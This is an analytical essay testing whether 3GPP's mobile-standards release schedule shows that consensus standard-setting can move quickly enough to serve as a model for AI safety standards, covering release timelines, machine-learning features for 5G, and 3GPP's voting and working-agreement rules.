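# 3GPP's release schedule as evidence that consensus standards can move quickly

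## The argument from 3GPP, and what 3GPP is

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project, or 3GPP, writes the technical specifications for mobile phone networks. It is a collaboration of seven regional standards bodies and dates from 1998. The participating companies come from rival countries and include phone makers, equipment makers and network operators, many of which compete directly. Even so, 3GPP completes a new numbered set of specifications, called a release, roughly every one to two years.

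Some people treat that record as evidence about standard-setting in general. Consensus standards have a reputation for taking a very long time, and 3GPP looks like a counterexample. The argument is that if telecoms rivals can keep agreeing on something as intricate as a 5G network, then AI developers, governments and researchers might agree on AI safety standards at a similar pace.

### What a consensus standard is

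The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2 (ISO/IEC, 2004), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which have since confirmed it as current. Under Guide 2, a standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use and is "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, 2025).

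Guide 2 also defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces this wording in its *consensus* (2013) entry. Only opposition from an important part of the interests concerned counts. The process must also seek to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note, consensus need not imply unanimity.

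So one stubborn objector does not prevent consensus, but a majority that ignores a serious objection has not reached it. The definition is loose between those two cases, so somebody has to judge whether an objection is substantial and whether the objector is important. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core standards, the committee chair makes that judgment. 3GPP's rule book, the *Working Procedures* (2025), contains the Guide 2 definition of consensus almost word for word.

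### Why consensus has a name for slowness

Farrell's *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (1996) described the making of formal compatibility standards as "marred by severe delays". Practitioners surveyed by the US National Research Council in 1990 also named delay as a major problem, according to Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011).

Farrell and Simcoe explain the difficulty with a small game. Two firms must each pick a design. Each earns C if both pick the same one and B if they pick different ones. When C is larger than B, both want to agree. But the firm whose favoured design wins earns an extra D, perhaps from patent licences or because its products already fit. If D is close to zero, the firms can settle the matter in a meeting. As D grows, each has more reason to hold out for its own design.

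Under consensus rules, a firm that holds out can block a proposal or at least delay it. Economists often model this as a war of attrition, in which the side that can bear to wait longest wins. In a 1988 model by Farrell and Garth Saloner, which Farrell and Simcoe summarise, such a committee reaches a common standard more often than an open contest between designs in the market, but takes longer.

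Some of the delay is useful because the technology improves while the committee talks. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, built a bargaining model to separate useful delay from waste. In that model, a committee can be expected to run past the efficient stopping point only when members both gain privately if their own design wins and have no cheap way to compensate the losers.

Simcoe then tested the idea on 2,601 proposals submitted to IETF committees between 1993 and 2003. A standard took 774 days on average. Documents that the IETF published without endorsing, which gave firms little to fight over, still took 595 days. On those figures, most of the time went on ordinary drafting and review, but the share due to conflict grew as the internet became more commercial. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee added 7.8 days, and participation rose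 by about 30 points during the 1990s, which added roughly eight months to a typical standard.

ISO's own timetables are roughly similar in length. An older ISO planning sheet allows up to three years on the default track and two on an accelerated one, while Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months.

By this reasoning 3GPP should be slow, which makes its schedule interesting. Its members sell competing products and hold patents on the technology under discussion, so D is probably large.

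### How 3GPP is built

3GPP began as a way for standards bodies from different parts of the world to jointly write the specifications for third-generation (3G) networks. It also took over maintaining GSM, the second-generation system that had matured at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI's *Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP)* page describes the progression from there through 4G to 5G. Work on 6G is under way, and in June 2026 more than 590 delegates met in Singapore and approved a timetable for the first 6G specifications, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026).

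3GPP is not a legal entity. Its rule book describes it as a collaborative activity between seven recognised standards bodies: ARIB and TTC in Japan, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, ETSI in Europe, TSDSI in India and TTA in South Korea. These organisational partners set general policy, supply the money and staff, and jointly own the copyright in the specifications. 3GPP is still formally temporary, and the partners must confirm every year that it should continue.

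To take part in 3GPP, a company must join one of the seven bodies and register through it as an individual member. It undertakes to contribute to the work and to use the results as far as feasible. A large corporate group may hold several memberships through different regional bodies. Each member acts in its own right, whereas in ISO and IEC, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, each country has one vote and companies have to work through national committees.

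3GPP also has market representation partners, which are industry associations such as the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators. They advise on market requirements but have no authority to set standards.

Three plenary groups carry the technical responsibility:

- Radio Access Networks covers the radio link between phones and base stations.
- Service and System Aspects covers services, security and the overall architecture, and has particular responsibility for keeping the whole system coherent.
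- Core Network and Terminals covers the protocols of the central network and its interfaces with phones and with outside networks.

Each plenary group meets four times a year and has working groups beneath it. The site menu on 3GPP's *Mobile News* page lists fifteen numbered working groups: five for radio, six for system aspects and four for the core network. 3GPP calls its work "contribution-driven", meaning that member companies write the proposals. Delegates debate the proposals in a working group, which sends those it agrees on to the plenary for approval. A Project Co-ordination Group, made up mainly of the partners' representatives, sits above the three plenaries and sets the overall time frame.

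3GPP's rule on national differences may prevent a lot of argument. When a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, 3GPP must include it in the specifications as an option, and the plenary groups should not debate whether it belongs there.

### From specification to standard

Strictly speaking, 3GPP produces specifications. It states that these have "no legal standing" until one of its seven partners, or a national body acting for a partner, publishes them as its own. This happens after the freeze, the point at which 3GPP stops adding functions to a release and allows only corrections. ETSI, for example, then publishes the text as a European standard document, and ATIS publishes it as an American one.

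The partners have promised to use their best endeavours to do this in a timely manner, though the rules set no deadline. Under the rules, they should leave the technical content unchanged, but they may add non-technical parts and describe which options they have chosen. If a partner cannot resolve comments from its public consultation, it should send them to the relevant plenary group.

Some of 3GPP's specifications also go to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, which issues the formal global recommendations on radio interfaces. For 5G, ATIS submitted the radio specifications to the ITU, but 3GPP did not submit the design of the core network and relied on partners such as ETSI to publish it. IEEE ComSoc attributes this choice to a wish for rapid deployment.

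IEEE ComSoc insists that the trade press is therefore wrong to call 3GPP's output standards. That is correct under Guide 2, whose definition of a standard requires approval by a recognised body. The distinction probably matters little for the argument about speed, because the rivals bargain inside 3GPP and the regional bodies have been asked not to reopen the technical content of the text they adopt. But anyone who measures how long a mobile standard takes has to decide whether to count up to 3GPP's approval or the regional bodies' approval.

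### Who has proposed 3GPP as a model for AI

The most explicit proposal is *Achieving Global AI Governance*, a 2024 article by Bruno Galmar, who teaches introductory AI at National Central University in Taiwan. From 2003 to 2005 he was a junior engineer working on 3G phones, a job that included reading 3GPP specifications. The article responds to a remark by Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, that global governance has historically not been easy to establish. Mensch gave open-source software as a case where it had worked. Galmar adds 3GPP, a partnership that brought a new technology into worldwide use, and asks why AI governance should not follow its example. He suggests that 3GPP's seven partner bodies could take the lead on some of the technical standards.

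He then criticizes his own proposal. He recalls that during the 3G rollout, the worry was whether radio waves from phones and masts might damage people's health, and safety guidelines dealt with that. He does not remember reading any document that assessed wider risks to society. The specifications he worked with aimed at a smoother experience, such as a video that keeps playing as the phone moves from one network to another. He now thinks such improvements may have contributed to the compulsive phone use he sees in his students. He does not blame the mobile industry alone, but he expects that copying 3GPP for AI, with minimal input from civil society, would cause further social problems.

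Galmar bases his case on worldwide deployment. He does not mention the release schedule or ask whether 3GPP reaches agreement quickly, so the argument from speed needs separate support.

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* proposes a different model, internet governance, and gives ICANN, the organisation that manages domain names, as the example. Nokia, which takes part in 3GPP, comes close to reversing the comparison. It says that ISO and similar bodies supply general guidance on AI, and that bodies like 3GPP adapt this guidance to telecoms and "operate on longer timelines" because their documents are so detailed.

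Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, make the fullest case against borrowing from network standards. They compare AI with the internet, where the newer and nimbler IETF succeeded after ISO had largely failed, and doubt that AI can repeat this. Companies had their own reasons to write internet standards because the standards let machines connect, whereas AI is "not like a rail gauge" and companies can mostly sell it without agreeing on anything. They propose that the established bodies standardise settled practice and leave the newest technical questions to faster-moving consortia and government AI safety institutes.

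### The argument in four premises

A single fast consensus body would refute the claim that consensus standards are always slow. A conclusion about AI safety needs more than that one example. The full argument has four premises, and each depends on different conditions.

1. 3GPP is fast. This needs a measure and something to compare it with. The interval between releases is one measure. The lead time, from the start of work to the finished specification, is another, and the two can come apart: a body that works on several releases at once could finish one every 18 months although each takes three years. The comparison also has to be fair, because a release bundles hundreds of documents and an ISO project usually yields one.

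2. 3GPP works by consensus. A definition in a rule book does not establish this. The practice has to fit it, so that the groups deal with serious objections and do not merely outvote or outlast the objectors. 3GPP's rules do allow a vote when agreement fails. If votes, or the weight of a few very large companies, settle most of the hard questions, the case is evidence about some other method. Farrell and Simcoe note that a dominant player who imposes a standard can also be quick.

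3. Identifiable features of 3GPP cause its pace. The literature on delay offers candidates. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, show in a model that a neutral party with power to break deadlocks can improve on a pure war of attrition. Their later chapter adds an early start, before firms have committed to rival designs, and partial standards that leave the disputed parts open. But it is not enough that 3GPP has a given feature and is also fast. Somebody would have to compare it with bodies that lack the feature, or with 3GPP at a time when it worked differently. The cause could also lie outside the organisation altogether, in the market its members sell to.

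4. Those features exist for AI safety standards, or somebody could create them. If they exist already, it should be possible to point to them. If they do not, the argument needs a party with both the power and a motive to bring them about, for instance a government or a group of large customers. The features would also have to do the same work in a new setting, where the aim is to limit harm and not to make products work together. And the standards that came out would have to be good at limiting harm. Galmar's recollection of 3G is a reason to treat that as a separate requirement, since by his account the specifications did what their authors intended and nobody had asked what else they might do.

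## What a release is and how long one takes

Each release is complete enough for engineers to build a whole mobile system from it. An operator buying equipment must be able to specify what it is buying, and it can hardly order "the current state of about four thousand documents", in the words of WhatTheSpec's *What a Release is, and what freezing one costs*, a chapter of an online course on 3GPP's rules. So 3GPP freezes the text from time to time and puts later additions into the next release. The first number in each document's version is its release number, so version 19.2.0 of a specification belongs to Release 19.

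WhatTheSpec's catalogue lists each specification once for every release it appears in. It has 20,793 entries across 19 releases, an average of nearly 1,100 documents per release. That average overstates how much is newly written, because 3GPP reissues a document under the new release number even when nothing in it has changed.

### How a feature gets into a release

Under 3GPP's manual of working methods (ETSI, 2022), any member company can propose an addition to the system. The proposal has to define its scope, give a schedule and name a rapporteur, the delegate who will manage the work. At least four member organisations must back it and offer to take part actively. A working group may not do substantial work on the idea until the plenary has approved it.

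A large idea often starts as a study item. The working group investigates whether the idea is feasible, sometimes including whether it makes commercial sense, and writes a non-binding technical report. If the findings are favourable, one or more work items follow to produce the binding text. Most features are still optional. A feature's description should answer the question "what do I get for my money?", and operators and manufacturers decide for themselves whether to build it.

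The delegates write the specifications in three stages, a method that 3GPP took over from the ITU:

- Stage 1 describes the service as its user would see it.
- Stage 2 sets out the architecture, meaning the functions that the network needs and the information that passes between them.
- Stage 3 defines the protocols, down to the individual bits of each message.

Suppose 3GPP wanted networks to locate phones more accurately. In stage 1 the delegates would decide how accurate the position has to be. In stage 2 they would decide which part of the network calculates it and what measurements it needs from the phone. In stage 3 they would write the messages that carry those measurements. One working group normally handles the requirements, and another handles the architecture and then passes the detailed work to the groups responsible for the protocols. A new feature typically produces at least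 three new specifications, one for each stage, and changes to existing ones.

A draft's version number roughly shows its progress. It starts at 0 and moves to 1 when the working group thinks the text is at least 60% stable. It moves to 2 when the group judges the text at least 80% stable and asks the plenary to approve it. Once the plenary approves the draft, the version number becomes the release number. The percentages are "obviously subjective", according to the manual.

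### Freezing the text

3GPP freezes a release one stage at a time. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the 5G part of that release. Puneet Jain of Intel chairs the Service and System Aspects plenary, and Wanshi Chen of Apple chaired the radio plenary until 2025. Stage 1 froze in June 2025. The target for stage 2 was September 2026, after a checkpoint in June at which at least 80% of the work had to be ready. Stage 3 should freeze in March 2027, and the release ends when the machine-readable code freezes in June 2027.

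That code is there because 3GPP writes parts of its specifications in formal notations that software tools can process. One, ASN.1, describes the structure of messages, such as those between a phone and a base station. Another, OpenAPI, describes the interfaces through which core network functions call one another. Manufacturers can generate some of their software from these files, so an error in a file can end up in products. 3GPP's support staff check each OpenAPI file for syntax errors before issuing a new version.

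3GPP's overview page, *Releases*, lists two dates for each release, the functional freeze and an end date that indicates when the detailed protocols become stable. The end date normally falls one or two plenary meetings after stage 3 freezes. 3GPP holds its plenaries in March, June, September and December, so the gap is usually three to six months, and freeze dates almost always fall in one of those four months.

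### Changing a specification after approval

Once the plenary has approved a specification, members can make technical changes to it only through change requests. Any individual member may submit one, on a form that gives the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. The responsible working group discusses the request and may ask for revisions. The plenary should then accept, reject or postpone it as a whole.

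Before a freeze, a change request can add or alter functions. Afterwards, it can normally only correct an error that causes "frequent and serious misoperation" (which delegates call a FASMO), fix an earlier change that was entered incorrectly, or bring one specification into line with functions that the release already has elsewhere. A plenary can still add a function to a frozen specification if it reaches consensus that the case is exceptional.

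Delegates can correct old releases, but they add new functions only to the latest open one. If they find a serious error in a function that appears in Releases 17, 18 and 19, they write a matching change request for each release, and the plenary considers the requests together.

More than a quarter of the 673 change requests at the June 2026 meeting of the Service and System Aspects plenary concerned releases that 3GPP had nominally finished. WhatTheSpec's *Release planning* counts 487 requests to Release 20, which was still open, 143 to Release 19, 36 to Release 18 and 7 to Release 17. Release 19 had ended six months earlier and Release 17 four years earlier. Finished releases probably account for a smaller share of separate errors, because one error can generate several matching requests. The plenary also noted that working groups should take care over changes to frozen releases, because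 operators already run networks on them.

### When a feature is late

Under the manual's general policy, 3GPP should keep to a freeze date as far as possible, even if it cannot include every planned feature, and should move unfinished features to the next release.

If part of a feature is late but not vital, the plenary can drop it or move it to a later release. This may mean removing text that delegates have already added, so that no incomplete function remains. If the work looks likely to be a few months late, the working group can file an exception sheet to ask for more time. The extension is generally no longer than two plenary cycles, or six months, and the group must give the work high priority in return.

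When stage 1 of Release 20 froze in June 2025, one set of requirements, for railway communications, was not ready. The plenary granted an exception, the working group finished the requirements later, and Jain and Chen now list them as frozen with the rest.

According to the change history in WhatTheSpec's *3GPP 21.900 v20.0.0*, the rules on separate freeze dates for each stage and on exception sheets entered the manual in 2008, ten years after 3GPP began. Comparing releases from before and after the change can therefore help assess the third premise, about what causes 3GPP's pace.

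The manual does allow 3GPP to delay the freeze if so many important features are late that the release would contain little that is new. At least once, 3GPP has also postponed a release without changing its content. In December 2020, the plenaries set later dates for Release 17 because of the pandemic, and 3GPP's *Release 17 timeline agreed* stressed that the content remained as the members had approved it a year before. The new schedule, set more than a year ahead, had stage 3 freezing in March 2022 and the code in June 2022, and 3GPP met both dates.

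### An example: machine learning on the radio link

3GPP has worked on machine learning for the 5G radio interface, the link between phone and base station, over two complete releases and part of a third. Ericsson's *How we’re solving the standardization challenges of tomorrow’s AI-driven networks* explains what the machine learning is for. The technical description is clear, but the account of who contributed what needs some caution because Ericsson sells network equipment and credits itself with several of the solutions.

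One use is choosing a beam. A 5G base station sends beams in different directions, and a phone normally measures the strength of all of them so that the station can pick the best. A trained model can predict the best beam from measurements of only a few, which saves time and power. Another use is positioning. The usual method infers distance from a signal's round-trip time, and it works badly when something blocks the direct path. A model can instead recognise the characteristic pattern of signals from a given spot. Models can also predict some of the channel state information, which is the phone's report on how the radio path affects the signal. A moving phone otherwise has to measure and report this often.

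In Release 18 the delegates studied these uses and worked out a general framework for managing a model from training to replacement, including how to monitor its performance and where its data would come from. Binding text followed in Release 19. Jain and Chen summarise that text as covering a framework for one-sided models (those that run entirely in the phone or entirely in the network), beam prediction, positioning and the prediction of channel state information.

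The kind of thing that the delegates had to specify is easiest to see in the signalling. For an ordinary feature, a phone tells the base station that it supports the feature, and the base station switches it on. With a trained model this is not enough. A model that predicts beams well in one cell may fail in the next, where the beams have a different shape. The right model may not be on the phone at all, because storage is limited, or the battery may be too low to run it. So the exchange now has four steps:

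1. The base station asks which machine-learning functions the phone supports.
2. The phone reports them.
3. The base station sends the information that the phone needs to judge whether its models suit the present conditions.
4. The phone signals when a function is applicable and available.

3GPP did not specify the models themselves. Juan Montojo of Qualcomm, the rapporteur for the work, told an ETSI conference in February 2025 that there were no plans in sight to do so, according to 3GPP (2025). The priorities he listed were all things around the model, such as operator control, performance monitoring, switching models on and off, data collection and testing. 3GPP also assumed that companies finish training their models before deploying them, so the work did not cover models that keep learning after deployment.

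3GPP left out or postponed other parts. Delegates discussed at length whether the network should transfer models to phones. Ericsson argued against it because network and phone makers would have had to coordinate their engineering closely and add a lot of text to the standard. In Release 19, 3GPP concentrated on "over-the-top" delivery, in which a model reaches the phone as ordinary data without the network managing it. 3GPP sent the collection of training data from phones to a working group for further study.

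3GPP recognises leaving things out as a way to save time. Under its manual, delegates decide before the main work begins how much a work item needs to specify and how much they can leave open "to speed up the work". Speed was probably not the only reason here. Phones differ so much in hardware and software that Ericsson considers a single model for all of them impractical, and phone makers do not always want to expose the data involved. Still, agreeing on how to switch a model on and off settles much less between rivals than agreeing on what it should do.

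The harder cases, which involve two-sided models, moved to Release 20. In these models, the phone compresses its channel report with one half and the base station reconstructs it with the other. The two halves have to work together even though they may come from competing companies, so the Release 20 work includes training between vendors.

Release 17 ended in June 2022 and Release 19 in December 2025. If the study began around the end of Release 17, the one-sided models took roughly three and a half years from first study to finished specification. The two-sided models will have taken about five years if Release 20 ends on schedule. Large features often seem to be studied in one release and specified in the next. For example, ATIS (2024) listed machine learning for mobility, which helps when a phone moves from one cell to another, as a Release 19 study, and it is now a Release 20 feature.

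### The interval between releases

The release interval is the time between the end dates of successive releases. The dates below for Releases 15 to 20 come from 3GPP. Those for Release 21 come from IEEE ComSoc's report of the timetable that 3GPP's plenaries approved in June 2026.

| Release | Functional freeze | End date | Months since previous end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2019 | June 2019 | – |
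| 16 | July 2020 | July 2020 | 13 |
| 17 | March 2022 | June 2022 | 23 |
| 18 | March 2024 | June 2024 | 24 |
| 19 | September 2025 | December 2025 | 18 |
| 20 | March 2027 (projected) | June 2027 (projected) | 18 |
| 21 | December 2028 (projected) | March 2029 (projected) | 21 |

3GPP treats future dates as proposals that may change. The Release 21 dates had not changed by October 2026, when Mercer (2026) gave the same two months in *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*. The next plenaries open in Boston on 7 December 2026.

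3GPP completed four releases after Release 15 in the 78 months between June 2019 and December 2025, an average of 19.5 months each. Including the two projected releases does not change the average. The usual description, a release every one to two years, is therefore accurate, though five of the six intervals are a year and a half or longer. 3GPP falls short of its own aim. The 2022 manual recommends that members plan features around "approximately annual" releases, and only the interval before Release 16 comes close.

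### The time from start to finish

How long a release takes is harder to establish, because 3GPP's overview page gives no start dates. StreamingMeme's *3GPP Details 20 Mobile Telecommunications Releases, Including Open Release 21*, a news aggregator's summary of 3GPP's portal, lists Release 20 as opening on 14 March 2024 and ending on 18 June 2027. That is about 39 months, more than twice the interval between releases. Release 21 opened on 4 November 2025 and should end in March 2029, about 40 months later.

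So 3GPP does work on several releases at once. If the pace is steady, a simple ratio gives the average number in progress:

releases in progress = lead time ÷ release interval

For Release 20 this is 39 ÷ 18, or about 2.2, and for Release 21 it is 40 ÷ 21, or about 1.9. The number is sometimes higher. Three releases were open when Release 21 began in November 2025, because Release 19 had five weeks left and Release 20, then 20 months old, was still in progress. A timeline chart that 3GPP published in 2024 also shows maintenance of Release 18 running alongside Releases 19 and 20.

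The 39-month figure is approximate because start dates are. 3GPP counts a release as open once the plenary approves its first work item, which can happen long before most delegates turn to the release. Stage 1 of Release 20 did not freeze until June 2025, 15 months after the formal opening, and Jain and Chen label the 5G part of Release 20 an 18-month release. By that count, 39 months is too long. But it is too short for work items that members moved from an earlier release, such as the two-sided machine-learning models, because work on them began before the release they ended up in had opened.

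Small changes can go through much faster. If a working group can finish an enhancement within a single plenary cycle, the plenary may approve the project and the resulting text at the same meeting, for a lead time of about three months. An average over everything in a release would not describe either these enhancements or the features that took five years very well.

### The 6G timetable

For 6G, Release 20 will produce only reports, as Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G* explains, and Release 21 will produce the first binding specifications. The 6G work shows better than an ordinary release how long 3GPP needs for something largely new. The milestones below combine the overall timetable from IEEE ComSoc with the radio dates from Qualcomm (2026).

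| Milestone for Release 21 | Date |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 freeze, and approval of the 6G work package | March 2027 |
| Checkpoint: stage 2 at least 80% complete | March 2028 |
| Stage 2 freeze | June 2028 |
| Freeze of the physical layer, the lowest level of the radio link | September 2028 |
| Stage 3 freeze | December 2028 |
| Code freeze and end of the release | March 2029 |

Binding work on 6G began earlier than the table suggests. In March 2026 the Service and System Aspects plenary approved a work item on 6G requirements, which FirstNet Authority (2026), the US agency for the public-safety network, regards as the start of binding 6G work. The code freeze comes three years after that approval. The work item followed a study of 6G use cases, which itself followed a workshop in Rotterdam in May 2024. Counting from the workshop, the first 6G specification will take 58 months.

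Much of the work overlaps. The main study of the 6G radio is due to finish in June 2027, three months after the plenary approves the work package that depends on it. Guy Daniels, an analyst quoted by IEEE ComSoc, describes the March approval as a placeholder for three of the radio working groups, which will settle their content in June. He thinks the overlap is deliberate. Each radio group then has six quarters to specify a new generation. Some studies labeled Release 20 will continue after Release 20 has ended. The first studies of the core network protocols have a target of September 2027, as Microwave Journal reported, and the target for one on lawful interception is December 2027.

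3GPP also fixed the date before answering some basic questions about the content. At the June 2026 meeting where the plenaries approved the timetable, they could not agree on how operators should migrate from 5G to 6G. The chair of the radio plenary said that "no decisions were possible" and hoped for input in September. The operator Vodafone warned that a September decision would be useful only if the plenary stopped putting off the choices that affect hardware. The joint session also scheduled a December 2026 checkpoint on some aspects of the division of work between the radio side and the core network.

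Setting a date first is risky, since delegates may later have to choose between a poor decision and a late release. So far, though, the practice seems to have kept the forecast stable. 3GPP (2025) projected in its June magazine that the Release 21 code freeze would come no earlier than March 2029, and a year later the plenaries chose that month.

### From specification to working network

Commercial service starts some time after a release is frozen, because equipment makers still have to build to the specification and operators have to buy and install the equipment. Mercer puts commercial 6G services at around 2030, roughly a year after the code freeze, which would be about six years after the Rotterdam workshop. An individual feature may never launch, since operators and manufacturers are free to ignore it. 3GPP can also shorten the wait by marking a feature for early implementation, which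 lets companies build it into equipment based on an older release. The working group then writes a report on how to do so.

Customers notice new mobile generations, but these come much less often than releases. Devopedia's *3GPP Release* lists Release 99 as the first 3G release and Release 8 as the first 4G release. 5G began with Release 15, which ended in June 2019. The first 6G release, Release 21, should end in March 2029, almost ten years later. The releases in between mostly extend a system that already works. 3GPP keeps some of the old system even when it changes generation. For example, its members have agreed that 6G will largely reuse the 5G channel codes, which protect data against transmission errors.

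### In what sense 3GPP is fast

3GPP describes a release's end date as indicative only, because it expects a considerable number of refinements and corrections for at least two years afterwards. If those two years count, Release 20 will have taken about 63 months from its opening to a settled text. That would be a harsh measure, though, because companies don't wait for the corrections before they build products, and other standards bodies also have to maintain their standards after publication.

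Test specifications, which describe how to check that equipment behaves as required, may lag "by some considerable time", as may the specifications for operating and maintaining a network. Under the manual, the freeze must not wait for them, so a manufacturer or operator may still lack some of what it needs when a release officially ends. Any comparison with a body that publishes requirements and test methods together should add this delay to 3GPP's time.

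3GPP's lead time looks ordinary. A release takes 39 or 40 months, which is longer than the 18 to 36 months for an ISO standard and the average of about 25 months that Simcoe found at the IETF. The comparison is unfair to 3GPP because the ISO and IETF figures are for single documents. But even a large single feature is no faster than a release, if machine learning for the radio link is typical. Somebody with a substantial new idea can expect to wait three years or more for an agreed 3GPP specification.

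3GPP stands out for how much it delivers and how regularly. Every 18 to 24 months it completes a coherent update to an entire mobile system, and companies can plan products around the date. The revised Release 17 dates suggest that it has been punctual recently, as does Release 19, whose functional freeze came in September 2025 as planned. In June 2026, all the 5G projects in Release 20 were also on schedule.

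3GPP can meet its release deadlines more easily because it can postpone features that are not ready. Counting the features dropped from each release would show how much it relies on this. When a feature misses a release, its supporters can try for the next one, about a year and a half later, so they have less reason to delay everyone else.

The first premise of the argument from 3GPP therefore holds for regular updates to a system that members already share. The 6G timetable is the better guide to how long a first agreement on something new takes. Members have allowed nearly five years for 6G, with 5G as a starting point.

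## What counts as consensus in 3GPP

The argument's second premise is that 3GPP works by consensus. Most proposals meet no sustained opposition, so the premise depends on how 3GPP handles the ones that do.

The current *Working Procedures* (3GPP, 2026), in effect since 13 January, require plenaries and working groups to try to reach consensus on all issues. The rules encourage informal methods, such as a show of hands. If these fail, the chair can call a vote. Ordinary members can force a vote only by challenging a working agreement, a tentative decision that a chair declares when a large majority favours an approach but a few members still object.

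### The voting rules

A proposal passes if at least 71% of the votes cast are in favour, and abstentions do not count as votes. Each voting member has one vote, whatever its size, and can also cast proxy votes for up to five others at a face-to-face meeting. The quorum is 30% of the members entitled to vote. A member normally gains the right to vote at the second face-to-face meeting it attends and loses it after missing three in a row.

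Each member has one vote, but a large company can hold several memberships and so have several votes. Since 2024, the rules have limited each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than 8 through any one regional body. Companies declare for themselves which group they belong to.

Suppose a plenary has 200 members entitled to vote, so that the quorum is 60. If 62 vote for a proposal and 24 vote against, it passes with 62/86, or 72.1%. If one supporter changes sides, the share drops to 61/86, or 70.9%, and the proposal fails. In general, with F votes for and A against, the proposal passes when

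F ÷ (F + A) ≥ 0.71, which means F ≥ 2.45 × A.

So a proposal needs about two and a half supporters for every opponent to pass. But the supporters do not have to be a majority of the membership. The 62 in the example are 31% of those entitled to vote, and 43 votes out of 60 would be enough in a ballot that only just reached its quorum.

The corporate cap matters most in small ballots. A group with 16 votes can block a proposal alone only if members cast 55 votes or fewer, so it could not do so in this plenary. Two such groups voting together could block one in a ballot of up to 110 votes.

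The chair must phrase each question so that a yes vote means taking action. "Shall the new work item be approved?" and "Shall the existing work item be stopped?" are both proper questions, and each needs 71% to pass. A minority of 30% can therefore keep a project from starting but cannot end it once it has begun.

When a group must choose between options A and B, the chair decides which to put to a vote first, and the group votes on the other only if the first fails. Suppose that of 100 voters, 45 want only A, 45 want only B and 10 would accept either. Each option gets 55 votes, which is too few to pass. If instead 15 want only A, 15 want only B and 70 would accept either, whichever option the chair puts first wins with 85 votes. The chair therefore has real power when most voters would accept either option, but very little when most will accept only one.

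A member who opposes the chair's ruling on a vote can appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group. The seven regional bodies have one vote each there, and five votes are just enough to pass the same 71% threshold. The chair's ruling stands during the appeal, so work continues. The previous edition of the rules (3GPP, 2025) also required members to exhaust these appeals before taking 3GPP or its officials to court.

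### Working agreements

3GPP added working agreements to its rules in 2009, eleven years after it began, so they cannot explain its pace in the first decade. They work like this:

1. The chair declares that a substantial majority supports an approach and that only a small minority maintains its opposition.
2. The group carries on as if it had agreed, and 3GPP lists the working agreement on its website.
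3. Opponents can challenge it until seven days before the next meeting of the working group or of its plenary, whichever comes first. That meeting has to be at least 14 days away.
4. If nobody challenges it, the matter is closed.
5. If somebody does, the members vote at that meeting, with no quorum. The agreement stands if it gets 71%. Otherwise the group must reverse every change it made on the strength of the agreement and go back to looking for consensus.

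A working agreement removes most of what a holdout gains by prolonging a dispute, since the majority's text goes ahead in the meantime and the dispute has an end date. In August 2024, for example, a working group could not agree on part of a study of energy saving in 5G networks. 3GPP listed the chair's working agreement on 23 August, an opponent challenged it, and the plenary voted to confirm it on 12 September, less than three weeks after the listing.

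3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements* page lists 59 separate cases between August 2011 and August 2024, or four or five a year.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it in time | 37 |
| Compromise, or the objector withdrew | 14 |
| Overturned by vote | 5 |
| Confirmed by vote | 3 |

Of the 59 disputes, 51 ended without a deciding vote. That fits the idea that a credible threat of a vote makes holdouts give way, but some holdouts may have thought the point was not worth another fight, and small companies may have lacked the staff to pursue it.

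The voted cases are more surprising because the challengers won five of the eight votes, although the procedure is meant for small minorities. In March 2019, the radio plenary approved three change requests over the sustained objection of two companies. The working agreement failed when it came to a vote at the next plenary, so more than 29% of the votes went against a text that only two companies had kept objecting to. Eight votes are too few to show how often chairs misjudge the level of support, but they suggest that the vote protects minorities as well as overriding them, and that some members who stay quiet during a discussion are not in favour.

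A vote can also settle the last issue holding up a feature. In 2012, the only issue still blocking a work item was a limit on the interference that phones in one frequency band could cause to neighbouring narrowband systems. The members had discussed it for a long time without agreeing, and the plenary confirmed the majority's figure by vote. Another group reached its figure in 2014 by averaging all the companies' proposals, then averaging the result with the second least stringent proposal. This still required a working agreement, which nobody challenged.

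### How often members vote

Most 3GPP ballots elect chairs and vice chairs. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* page lists more than a hundred such elections between March 2021 and May 2025, and 17 ballots on technical or procedural questions, about four a year. Those 17 ballots cover at most 14 separate disputes, because six of them come in pairs, a first and a second question at the same meeting. The number of disputes decided by a vote may be smaller still, because three of the ballots concern working agreements that appear in 3GPP's other list as settled by compromise or withdrawn.

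None of the 17 took place in the radio groups. These groups handle some of the most valuable technology, so this would be odd if 3GPP settled its largest commercial conflicts by voting. Their members can vote, and did so on working agreements in 2012, 2018 and 2019, but they seem to settle most disputes some other way.

Four votes a year is few compared with the hundreds of change requests that a plenary can handle at one meeting. What the Spec's *Two ways of deciding*, a chapter comparing 3GPP with the IETF, counts 97,521 meeting documents with the final status "approved" and 16,137 with the status "not pursued", which replaced "rejected" because some groups found that word unacceptable. The *Working Procedures* make consensus the normal way to reach decisions. The chapter concludes that 3GPP does not make its ordinary decisions by consensus, but it relies on the manual of working methods,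 which does not cover voting.

The low count does not show that everyone else agreed. Members can also avoid a vote by postponing a proposal, making it optional or never submitting it, and a list of ballots would not record any of that.

Agreement in 3GPP does not always require explicit approval. Working groups can make decisions by email between meetings, under rules that each group sets. In the example procedure in 3GPP's manual, as reproduced by WhatTheSpec, agreement is automatic if nobody comments within two weeks. That period has to end a week before the plenary that will receive the result.

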